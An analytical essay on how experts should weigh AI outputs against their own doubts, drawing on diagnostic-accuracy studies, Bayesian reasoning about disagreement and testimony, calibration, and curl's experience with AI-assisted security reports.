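These add up to 1 − pq, because under these assumptions the two agree only when both are right. So

P(AI right | they disagree) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which appeared in the journal Science in October 2026, provides figures for weighing an expert's doubts against an AI's output. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time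 with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without, according to Park's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a report on the South Korean news site iNews24. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Out of 100 of the journal's cases, the AI and a doctor with references would both be right in about 30 and would disagree in the other 70. The AI would be right in 53 of those 70, or 76%. On the emergency cases, it would be right in about 68% of disagreements.

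Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a closer result from May 2026, also on emergency cases. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. The last three columns of this table come from the formula, not from the studies, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Cases | AI's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | AI right when they disagree | Doctor right | Neither right |
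|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 83% | 36% | 76% | 9% | 16% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| OpenAI model, emergency cases | 67% | 55% | 48% | 29% | 24% |

In the third row, the AI is more accurate than the doctors, yet slightly more than half of the AI diagnoses that doctors dispute are wrong. A doctor can reasonably doubt the AI's diagnosis in these cases, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that her own is correct, because hers is wrong even more often. The sensible response to many of these disagreements would be to order another test.

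The formula p = 1/(2 − q) gives the accuracy p that an AI needs to be right in most disagreements with an expert whose accuracy is q. The AI needs to be right 69% of the time against a doctor who is right 55% of the time, and 91% of the time against an expert who is right 90% of the time.

Many questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a patient has an infection. If the AI and the expert disagree on such a question, one of them must be right, so the AI is right in a larger share of disagreements than when there are more possible answers. With an accuracy of 83% for the AI and 36% for the expert, that share would be 90% instead of 76%.

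### What could change the 76%

The doctor's and the AI's errors are rarely independent. A misleading scan can mislead both, and a textbook disease is easy for both. But this correlation makes less difference here than one might expect. Suppose the doctor was right only on journal cases that the AI also got right. The AI would then be right in 73% of disagreements, and the doctor in none. If instead their errors overlapped as little as the two accuracies allow, the AI would be right in 79% of disagreements and the doctor in the other 21%. For the emergency admissions, the AI's share would range from 62% to 73%. Sometimes the two will make the same wrong diagnosis. Those cases don't count as disagreements, so leaving them out raises the AI's share.

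The accuracies are open to more serious doubt, because neither the AI nor the doctors examined a patient. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a set-up in which a language model answers questions from the case record and makes up a realistic result when somebody orders a test that the record doesn't mention. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the true one. Working in text presumably suits an AI better than a doctor, who is used to looking at people. The journal also tends to publish cases because they are unusual, so a readiness to suspect rare diseases helps more there than it would in a clinic. The emergency admissions are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, which is a reason to prefer 68% to 76%.

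The doctors in the study were generalists, and Park reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. According to the formula, specialists would need to get about 80% of the journal cases right, more than twice the generalists' rate, before the AI was wrong in half of its disagreements with them. Some may well manage that within their own specialty. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should produce better figures.

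A doctor may also know something that the AI doesn't. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, note that professionals with private information are not necessarily wrong to depart from an algorithm's advice. How strong that information has to be depends on the two accuracies. On the journal cases, the AI's diagnosis is 8.7 times as likely to be right as the doctor's when they disagree (53 cases against 6). A finding that the AI never received would therefore have to be more than 8.7 times as probable under her diagnosis as under the AI's for hers to be more likely. On the emergency admissions, it would have to be more than 4.5 times as probable. A biopsy result could easily meet either threshold. A feeling that the patient "doesn't look like" someone with the disease might not, unless the doctor has reason to think that such feelings of hers are unusually reliable.

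The 76% is also an average over all disagreements, including the many in which the AI names a well-known disease that the doctor overlooked. The figure could be much lower for diagnoses that no competent doctor would have expected. Finding out would require counting those cases separately, because the two overall accuracies don't distinguish them from other disagreements.

### How experts weigh an AI's answer in practice

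Most experiments on how experts use AI advice find that they give it too little weight. In the cleanest comparison, Huang and colleagues gave 372 primary care physicians in Denmark, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, received a test result and then revised the estimate. The researchers presented the result, at random, as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, a urine test that physicians use routinely. Both had the same stated accuracy.

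The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. If a negative dipstick lowers a doctor's estimate from 50% to 25%, a change that is 41% smaller leaves her at about 35%. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology in general, but their prescribing and clinical practice were otherwise much like everyone else's, so they do not seem to have been better doctors who had less need for it.

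This discount was a mistake in the experiment, because the physicians knew how accurate the AI was. In a real clinic, the accuracy would be a manufacturer's claim, and a doctor could sensibly allow for some exaggeration. But general distrust does not explain everything the physicians did. On published estimates, the dipstick detects 81% of infections but also comes back positive for 42% of people who don't have one, so a positive result almost doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one cuts them to a third. The physicians took account of this difference with the dipstick but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They therefore gave too little weight to the AI's negative results and prescribed more antibiotics after them than after negative dipsticks.

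Physicians who used the AI also erred in the other direction. When Huang and colleagues told them that the AI's prediction already accounted for the dipstick result, they still responded to the result almost as if it were new evidence.

Radiologists do something similar. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 of them an AI trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Moehring told Krass (2025), in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but that access to it did not make them more accurate on average. They moved towards its assessment, though not far enough. They also forgot that its assessment came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image makes a radiologist think pneumonia is four times less likely, and the AI arrives at the same figure from the same shadow. If she combines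 the two as separate pieces of evidence, she will think pneumonia is 16 times less likely.

Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects averaged out to zero. A blanket rule to trust the AI more would therefore be too crude, since much of the benefit comes from knowing when its answer is informative.

In Moehring's other experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. The radiologists, by contrast, assessed their own X-ray readings fairly accurately but underrated the AI. Moehring suggests that radiologists have learned how far to trust themselves by making such judgments over many years.

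Some experts have good reason to override an algorithm. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation. Most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. An average for the whole profession would not justify banning overrides or allowing every judge to make them.

The AI proposed nothing strange in any of these experiments. It gave a probability that a patient had pneumonia or that a statement was true, which is what an expert would expect from it. So the reluctance the experiments measured is a response to the source of the advice or to the expert's own confidence, and any resistance to strangeness would add to it.

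### Scientists and ideas unlike their own

A large survey of scientists comes closer to measuring that resistance. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 26 language models read summaries of the questions that recent preprints had addressed and proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. The preprints' authors, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then rated the AI's ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and rated how willing they were to adopt them.

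The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study considered an AI idea more probable and more feasible, though less novel, the more closely it resembled their own. This preference may be partly justified, although Bao and colleagues treat it as a bias. The scientists had already written papers on the questions and knew how well the data supported their own hypotheses. An idea similar to one that has passed a test deserves a higher probability than an idea nobody has tested.

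That defence is incomplete. When a scientist rated two ideas as equally novel, feasible and probable, she was still more willing to adopt the one closer to her own. She may have had the right equipment and training for it, which would be a fair reason not to pursue the other idea but no reason to think it false. Probability also counted for about two and a half times as much as novelty in decisions to adopt an idea, which puts unconventional ideas at a disadvantage.

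Senior researchers, those with more citations, were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, especially in the social sciences, but they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower. In the terms of the first section, they declined to act on the ideas but did not disbelieve them. Perhaps they already had enough projects of their own or disliked working from a machine's suggestions. Either way, their reluctance gives a junior colleague little evidence that an idea is wrong.

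Bao and colleagues describe the skepticism of senior social scientists as "earned" because AI ideas in social science received lower marks for novelty, feasibility and probability than those in any other field, and seniority does not account for the low marks. They suggest that language models do badly where a field has competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate. This is plausible, and the low marks show that the dissatisfaction extends well beyond a few eminent critics. But nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, and the marks came from members of the same field, who may share its habits of thought. The marks are therefore weak evidence that the skepticism is correct. Testing a few hundred of the ideas by experiment, including some that the raters thought improbable, would provide much better evidence.

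### Telling justified doubt from unfamiliarity

People can lose trust in an AI because its answers are strange, even when the strangeness doesn't affect their usefulness. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) showed current and expecting parents real failures by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The failures were paired so that other parents had rated both answers equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is baffling.

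The parents' estimate of the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the baffling mistakes than after the understandable ones. Only 39% of those who saw the baffling mistakes then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Inferring general unreliability from a baffling mistake would be fair with a human adviser, since someone who confuses car seats with baby food is probably confused about a lot else. It was misleading for this chatbot, because most of its answers were very useful. An expert who knows how an AI tends to fail may do better than these lay participants, although she has also spent her whole career learning to interpret human mistakes.

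The same design would work for experts. A researcher could collect already-checked outputs in familiar and unfamiliar styles, with correct and wrong outputs in each group, and record which ones the experts object to. Suppose an expert objects to 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones when the style is familiar, but to 95% of the wrong ones and 76% of the correct ones when it is unfamiliar. She catches more errors among the unfamiliar outputs and might conclude that her instincts are sharper there, but her likelihood ratio has dropped from 4 to 1.25. If 90% of the unfamiliar outputs are wrong, an objection from her raises that figure only to 92%. The base rate, rather than anything she noticed, would justify her doubt. If a better system produced unfamiliar outputs that were mostly correct, her objections would give her hardly any reason to keep doubting them.

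Without such an experiment, an expert can still ask how often a particular objection would apply to a correct output. "Nobody does it this way" applies to every unconventional output, so it doesn't help distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones. "This step divides by zero," however, almost never applies to a valid proof. When an expert names a fault, other people can also check it, and if they find that she misread the step, she learns something about her own reliability. Experts sometimes sense a real problem before they can say what it is, so a doubt can have value even when the expert can't name a fault, but it is only as reliable as her record with similar doubts.

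Experts can also check their doubt by imagining that the same output came from a different source. The Danish physicians would have revised their estimates more if the result had been labeled "dipstick" instead of "AI prediction". An expert who knows that two sources are equally accurate, and whose doubt disappears when the label changes, was reacting to the label. But experts can reasonably consider the source when they don't know how the two compare, because a trusted colleague who makes an odd suggestion has made good ones for years.

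The most direct evidence of whether an expert's sense of error is reliable is her record when she has overridden an AI before. A radiologist can look up how often later tests supported her reading over the system's, and a mathematician can count how many of the "obviously wrong" proofs she examined really were wrong. Few experts keep such a record, and they have had the least practice with strange outputs. An expert without a record has little reason to assume she is among the minority who beat the algorithm, since the judges who did worse presumably also thought they were beating it.

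## Deciding how much weight the AI's word deserves

An expert who knows how far to trust her own doubt also needs to know how far to trust the AI's answer. She is in much the same position as someone who hears a witness report something very unlikely. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued for about three centuries about how much to believe such a witness, at first in debates about miracles.

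### Hume and the extraordinary claim

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what to think of a man who says he saw a dead person come back to life. Either the dead person revived, or the witness lied or made a mistake. "I weigh the one miracle against the other," Hume wrote, and he rejected whichever was less likely. Because all experience is against dead people reviving, he thought a lie or a mistake was almost always the better explanation.

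In 1979, the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it back to Hume and complains that scientists now use it against anything new or unpopular. In his view, a claim is extraordinary only if a huge body of evidence contradicts that specific claim. Dropped stones have always fallen, so a claim that one floated would be extraordinary. But those falls were never evidence against aeroplanes, which have engines and wings.

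By that standard, many unconventional AI outputs are not extraordinary. A proof that uses an unfamiliar method conflicts with no established result, unlike a proof of a statement that has a known counterexample. But Deming goes too far when he argues that changing a single feature of an experiment cancels the evidence from earlier failures. Every new design for a perpetual-motion machine differs somehow from the ones that failed. Failures of similar attempts are still some evidence, which is why base rates are useful.

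### Price's reply

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. According to Stigler's *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), Price wrote about half of the published text and used its methods to argue against Hume in 1767.

Price first questioned how much uniform experience can prove. He calculated that if the tide has come in a million times without fail, the odds against its failing next time are probably around 1.5 million to one, which is still short of certainty. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave a simpler rule for someone with no other information. After n results of one kind and none of the other, the chance that the next one breaks the pattern is 1/(n + 2). If a method has failed in all 50 recorded attempts, then by this rule it has about a 2% chance of working on the next. A field's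 experience can justify a low prior, but 50 cases are too few to justify a minute one.

Price also argued that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Before a lottery draw, any particular result is extremely unlikely, yet an ordinary report convinces everyone that it happened. He imagined a newspaper that prints mostly unusual stories and gets two in three of them right. A reader who rejects nine of these stories because each event is rarer than a false report will reject about six true ones.

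### How likely an error was to produce this answer

Laplace compared two cases that show where Hume's reasoning works and where Price's does, and Earman uses them in *Hume's Abject Failure* to settle much of the dispute. In both, a witness is wrong one time in ten. In the first, somebody draws from an urn containing the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the witness reports 79. In the second, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports white. Both events had a prior probability of one in 1,000, but the report of 79 is 90% likely to be true and the report of white only 0.9%.

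The difference comes from what a mistaken witness would have reported. Someone who gets the number wrong has 999 false numbers to choose from and will rarely pick 79, while someone who gets the colour wrong after a black ball can only report white. Bayes' rule accounts for this through the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are 1 to 999 for both reports. For the number 79, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by about 0.0001, or roughly 9,000, so the improbability of that particular error cancels out the improbability of the event. For the white ball, the ratio is only 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is far too small to offset the prior odds.

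The same contrast applies to AI. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemical compounds is active against a bacterium. If a system that identifies the active compound 90% of the time picks compound 79, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the compounds, a chemist should be 90% confident that compound 79 is active. If she instead asks a system whether a single randomly chosen compound is active, and the system answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a "yes" is almost certainly a false alarm.

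Errors are often spread unevenly. Laplace supposed that the witness had bet on 79, so that whenever he lied he had a one in nine chance of naming that number. The probability that 79 really came up then drops from 90% to 7.5%. An AI has no bet to win, but it may still make some mistakes more often than others. If a diagnostic system tends to name one particular rare disease when it misdiagnoses a case, that diagnosis deserves much less belief than an equally rare one that the system hardly ever gives by mistake.

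Price allowed for witnesses with a motive to lie, but he overlooked how an honest mistake can favour one answer when few are possible. He claimed that if a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that somebody drew the only black ball from a heap of 100, the odds are nine to one that it happened. Earman shows that such reasoning fails, and the odds are actually 11 to one against. But Price would be right if the 90% were the share of reports of rare draws that had proved true, as with his newspaper, whose record came from unusual stories. As with the base rate for strange proofs, an expert should therefore ask which answers a system's record is based on. If they were routine, the expert still needs to allow for how surprising a new answer is, which a record based on surprising answers already does.

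Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, disputes Earman's low opinion of Hume and calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless". Laplace's arithmetic holds whichever of them reads Hume correctly.

### When two runs agree

Experts often respond to an odd answer by running the system again. Suppose each run is right 20% of the time, and a wrong run is equally likely to give any of 100 wrong answers. Two independent runs will both be right in 4% of cases. They will both be wrong in 64%, but will give the same wrong answer in only a hundredth of those, or 0.64% of all cases. So if they agree, the answer is right in 4 out of every 4.64 cases, or about 86%.

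Now suppose that half of all pairs of wrong runs coincide, because the question contains a trap that catches most of them. The runs then agree on a wrong answer in 32% of cases and on the right one in 4%, so an agreed answer has only an 11% chance of being right. If p is the chance that a run is right and c is the share of wrong pairs that coincide, then

P(right | the runs agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²·c)

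| Share of wrong pairs that coincide | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 86% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |

In the bottom row, agreement between two runs makes the answer less credible than it was after one run, because a second run matches a wrong answer 40% of the time and a right answer only 20% of the time.

Formulas that ignore the number of possible errors can be badly misleading. An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman reprints, combined witnesses by multiplying their chances of being wrong. On that method, if two runs that are each right 20% of the time agree, their answer has a 36% chance of being right (1 − 0.8²), however many wrong answers are possible. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, did better in 1838, when he showed that enough independent witnesses can establish almost anything. Earman adds that the witnesses need not be reliable,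 as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. When wrong answers are evenly spread, a third matching run raises the 86% to over 99%, although every run is usually wrong. But if a single popular mistake accounts for the overlap in the bottom row, a third match lowers the 11% to about 4%.

All these figures assume that the two runs succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful for two copies of one model, which have the same training and will tend to find the same questions easy or hard. Suppose that the second run repeats the first run's reasoning, right or wrong, one time in ten, and that the runs are otherwise independent with evenly spread errors. The 86% then falls to about 40%. If the second run repeats the first half the time, it falls to 23%. If the second run always repeats the first, the figure is 20%, and adding more runs that do the same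 doesn't raise it.

Philosophers make the same point about people. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* cites Alvin Goldman's argument that a source that merely repeats another adds no evidence, and Jennifer Lackey's reply that human experts usually do some checking before they repeat each other's views. With AI systems, agreement is better evidence when a different model reaches the same number by a different method than when one model gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, though models that learned from the same textbooks may still share the textbooks' errors. An expert can also estimate the overlap in errors between runs by running the system twice on questions with known answers and counting how often its wrong answers match.

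### Deferring to a better-informed source

Sometimes an expert disagrees with a system that has a better record than hers. Philosophers have proposed several ways to respond to disagreement, mostly for disagreements between people.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers a weather forecaster who has more information than he does and judges it well. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so should he. In symbols, P(H | her probability for H is x) = x, where P is his probability and H is the claim that it will rain. But if she says 5% without knowing that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Estimating that probability usually takes some guesswork with a human adviser, whereas an expert consulting an AI can often add the missing fact and run the system again.

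Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He weights an imperfect adviser's opinion by how reliable he expected the adviser to be. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes his rule that this expectation must date from before he thought through the disputed claim. Otherwise he could decide that he was the better judge merely by counting every disagreement as the other person's mistake. An expert would reason the same way by rejecting 50 AI answers without checking them and then citing the 50 "errors" as proof that the system is unreliable.

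Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, considers people who are equally reliable and have the same evidence, such as two jurors who reach opposite verdicts. He rejects the popular view that they should split the difference, as they would with two equally good thermometers that showed different temperatures. The jurors also have the evidence from the trial, and it still counts after they find out that they disagree. The juror who assessed it correctly can be justified in adjusting her view less than the one who got it wrong, but both may feel equally sure. Kelly's view therefore gives an expert a good reason to look at the evidence again, though she can't tell from her confidence alone whether she assessed it correctly.

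As Worsnip explains it, Linda Zagzebski takes the opposite approach and holds that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. The usual argument is that if the authority is right more often, people who mix in their own opinions will usually be less accurate than people who simply accept the authority's. An ideal reasoner might give her own view a little weight, but real people are overconfident and tend to give it too much. Lackey objects that an authority can say something obviously absurd, and a person who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to notice.

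Worsnip finds replacement most plausible for people who can't assess the evidence at all, such as an untrained person trying to interpret climate data. An expert judging an AI output in her own field can assess much of the evidence, even if the system has a better record than she does.

### Lange's case against replacement

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether AI outputs should replace an expert's reasons in Zagzebski's sense, and argues that the objections to doing so are stronger for AI than for people. One of his concerns is opacity. A system can overlook something its user knows, and if she can't see how it reached its answer, its good record may lead her to assume it has already taken her reasons into account. She may also be left with no grounds to examine if something goes wrong, as when a doctor drops his own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis.

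Lange also argues that AI systems don't show the signs of failure that people do. A human authority may hesitate, contradict herself or depart from the standards of her field, and listeners learn to notice. An AI system can deliver its worst answer in the same manner as its best. This point applies better to a program that returns only a diagnosis than to current language models, which can explain themselves at length. An explanation gives an expert something to check, but a wrong answer can also come with a fluent explanation.

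His alternative is a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output is one reason among others, although a weighty one. In practice, it means deferring to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
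- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's advice differs from Zagzebski's only when one of these exceptions applies. The exceptions matter a great deal for unconventional outputs, because a system with an excellent record on routine cases may have no record on strange ones. Lange thinks few current systems are reliable enough, or checked well enough, to deserve this default trust.

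### An objection to a better system

Suppose a structural engineer receives an unusual design for a steel joint from an AI system. The system's designs of this kind have proved sound 80% of the time, compared with 60% for her own. She notices that the calculation uses the strength of steel at room temperature, although the joint will sit beside a furnace.

On Elga's approach, she should ask how often she would raise an objection like this to a sound design and how often to an unsound one. Suppose the system produces 100 designs, 80 sound and 20 unsound. She finds a specific fault of this sort in 6 of the unsound designs and wrongly believes she has found one in 2 of the sound ones. When she reports a specific fault, the chance that the design is sound falls from 80% to 25%. If 14 of the unsound designs and 40 of the sound ones just look wrong to her, that feeling lowers the chance only to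 74%.

| Her rule | Sound designs accepted | Unsound designs rejected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every design | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reject a design if she finds a specific fault | 78 | 6 | 84 |
| Reject a design if it looks wrong | 40 | 14 | 54 |

Zagzebski's approach amounts to accepting every design. It does far better than rejecting whatever looks wrong, but it makes no use of the engineer's ability to find real faults. A defender could answer that people talk themselves into seeing specific faults in things they dislike. In this example, that would be a good answer if the engineer imagined faults in more than 6 of the 80 sound designs. Whether she should set aside her objections therefore depends on how often she imagines faults in sound designs, which she could find out from her past reviews.

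For Kelly, much depends on whether she is right about the steel. If she is, she can justifiably hold to her objection despite the system's better record, but not if the system allowed for the heat two pages later and she missed it. She should read those pages before she decides.

Lange's fourth condition applies if nobody told the system about the furnace. If the system had that information but used the wrong figure, his list fits less well, since one slip is neither a recurring error nor a reason the system lacked. But the slip would still count under his general principle that her own reasons keep their weight. He also suggests giving the AI the reason and asking it to reassess. This takes little effort and is often useful, but if the system then changes its answer, that proves little unless it would have kept its answer when given a mistaken objection.

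The better the system's record, the stronger the evidence needed to conclude that one of its designs is faulty. If 95% of the system's designs were sound and the engineer's rates of finding real and imagined faults stayed the same, a design in which she reported a specific fault would still have a 61% chance of being sound. She would have good reason to hold up construction while somebody checked the calculation, but not to assume that she was right.

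### A located error and a general feeling

The system's 80% record comes from designs that often looked wrong to the engineer, so her unease about another one is little evidence against it. But if she confirms that a design uses a wrong figure for the strength of steel, that figure is wrong however good the system's record is.

However, an error in a calculation does not show that its conclusion is false. The joint may have a large enough safety margin to hold even when hot, and a conjecture can be true even if an AI's proof of it fails. The error removes the argument's support for the conclusion, so the expert should return to what she would have thought without the argument. For a famous conjecture, that may still be that it is probably true.

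General implausibility is occasionally enough to reject a claim. Elga needs no detailed criticism of a forecast that it will rain eggplants, because everything known about weather counts against it. An AI design that produces more energy than it consumes should be rejected in the same way. Deming's distinction between claims that a mass of evidence contradicts and claims that are merely new matters here. Objecting that nobody builds joints a certain way appeals to what engineers are used to, while objecting that a joint would create energy from nothing appeals to how the world works. Even well-founded implausibility has limits, since, as Worsnip points out, established science can be very counterintuitive.

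### What stated confidence adds

Many AI systems can attach a probability to an answer. A system is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 90% of the answers a calibrated system gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration provides some of what Lange finds missing, because a low probability signals doubt, as a human adviser's hesitation does.

If a system is calibrated, an expert can use its confidence in a particular answer instead of its average record. Suppose the system that is right on about 80% of its designs gives half of them 95% confidence and the other half 65%. An engineer then raises a specific objection that is 12 times as likely against an unsound design as against a sound one. After the objection, a design from the confident half has a 61% chance of being sound, and a design from the other half has about a 13% chance. If she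 knew only the average record, she would put both at 25%.

An overconfident system can still be informative. If an expert knows from the system's record that only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, she can read "95%" as 70%. Without such a record, the figure is just another output whose reliability she doesn't know, like AlphaGo's estimate that it had a 70% chance of winning when it played the move that lost it game four.

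A system can be perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident about its unconventional answers. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. If 950 of the answers are conventional and 880 of those are right, then only 20 of the 50 unconventional answers are right. An expert who looks only at the overall result will give an unconventional answer a 90% chance of being right when she should give it 40%.

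## Revising the estimate as systems become more capable

Even a separate record of unconventional answers describes only the systems that gave them. When a better system arrives, an expert has to decide how much of the old record still applies. If she raises her estimate of how often its unconventional answers are right by as much as overall accuracy has improved, she could be badly wrong, because overall accuracy depends mostly on ordinary answers, the ones experts might have given themselves.

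### Overall accuracy and odd answers

When a system is less capable than the experts, most of its correct answers are ones they would also give, so an answer that departs from their view is usually a mistake. A system that has overtaken the experts in some respects makes fewer of these mistakes and also produces correct answers they would have missed. Both changes raise the share of unconventional answers that are correct.

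In a hypothetical case, a weaker system answers 1,000 questions and gives 245 unconventional answers, of which 5 (2%) are correct. A stronger system gives 65 unconventional answers, of which 40 (62%) are correct. The table also includes their conventional answers and two more systems.

| System | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, wrong | Odd, correct | Odd, wrong | Overall accuracy | Correct share of odd answers |
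|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 600 | 155 | 5 | 240 | 60.5% | 2% |
| Imitator | 895 | 55 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 10% |
| Stronger | 860 | 75 | 40 | 25 | 90% | 62% |
| Strongest | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 95% |

The imitator and the stronger system are equally accurate, but the imitator has only become better at reproducing expert answers and makes no more discoveries than the weaker system did. An expert who knows only that a system is right 90% of the time therefore can't tell whether one in ten or six in ten of its unconventional answers are correct.

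Oddness also becomes weaker evidence of error. The weaker system's wrong answers are more than 70 times as likely to be odd as its correct ones. For the stronger system the ratio is 5.6, so oddness is still evidence of error, even though most of its odd answers are right. The strongest system's answers are odd 10% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, so oddness is no longer evidence of error.

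As systems improve, their remaining errors look more ordinary. Odd answers make up 61% of the weaker system's errors but only 25% of the stronger system's, so an expert who examines only odd answers will miss three quarters of the stronger system's errors. One reason to expect this pattern in practice is that developers and graders easily notice bizarre errors and train them away, but miss plausible ones.

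Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview that over two months he had counted 12 or 13 new papers that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and from the style he was confident that language models had written them. Cranks used to leave this conjecture alone because they couldn't write anything intelligible about it. Litt used to recognise a nonsensical paper in about ten seconds, but now he needs a few minutes because the introduction may be reasonable.

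### Security reports to curl

The history of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, shows such a change in practice. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw, and a small team decides whether it is a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker could exploit. Each report is a claim that developers missed something in code they have reviewed and tested for decades. But the flaws are of familiar kinds, so the reports are less strange than an unfamiliar proof or a move like AlphaGo's.

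Before AI, about one in six security reports to curl described a real vulnerability, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. In January 2024, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that he had yet to find good examples of AI-made security reports, though he expected that people would eventually use AI productively for this. In 2025 he began banning anyone who submitted "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated reports, and OSnews quoted him as saying he had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

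Some of the junk was hard to recognise. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and attached a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. Brockmeier writes that the function named in the report did not exist and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that only about 5% of the reports in 2025 had proved genuine by early July. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. About 20% were obvious AI slop, but these cannot explain the whole decline, because only about 6% of the others were genuine. Stenberg had also noticed more bad reports that seemed to come from people, although he often suspected that AI was involved in those too.

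The first accurate report that seemed to involve AI came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser. Stenberg's team made about 50 fixes as a result. Most of the other items were minor or debatable, and Stenberg noted that remarkably few were completely false.

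Both good and bad reports then arrived for months. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 13 December that all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. The following week, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform it used for receiving them, and the team confirmed none, according to his next letter.

Curl had been paying $500 to $10,000 for genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg thought the money attracted junk reports. By his talk on 1 February 2026, only one report in 20 or 30 was genuine. Curl had stopped paying the day before, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In the same talk, he said AI tools had found more than 100 bugs that every other method had missed.

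The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. More of the reports that did not qualify as vulnerabilities now identified real bugs.

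### What survived review

A system's own certainty can be unreliable even when reports in general have a high success rate. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and sent the curl team a report with five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the team accepted only one, which was of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three others were false alarms about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

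One in five is close to the 15–16% for all reports, so the word "confirmed" seems to have added little, although five cases are too few to measure its value. The report also described about 20 bugs not classified as vulnerabilities, and barely any of those were false alarms. Mythos was therefore good at finding bugs but much less reliable at identifying whether an attacker could exploit them.

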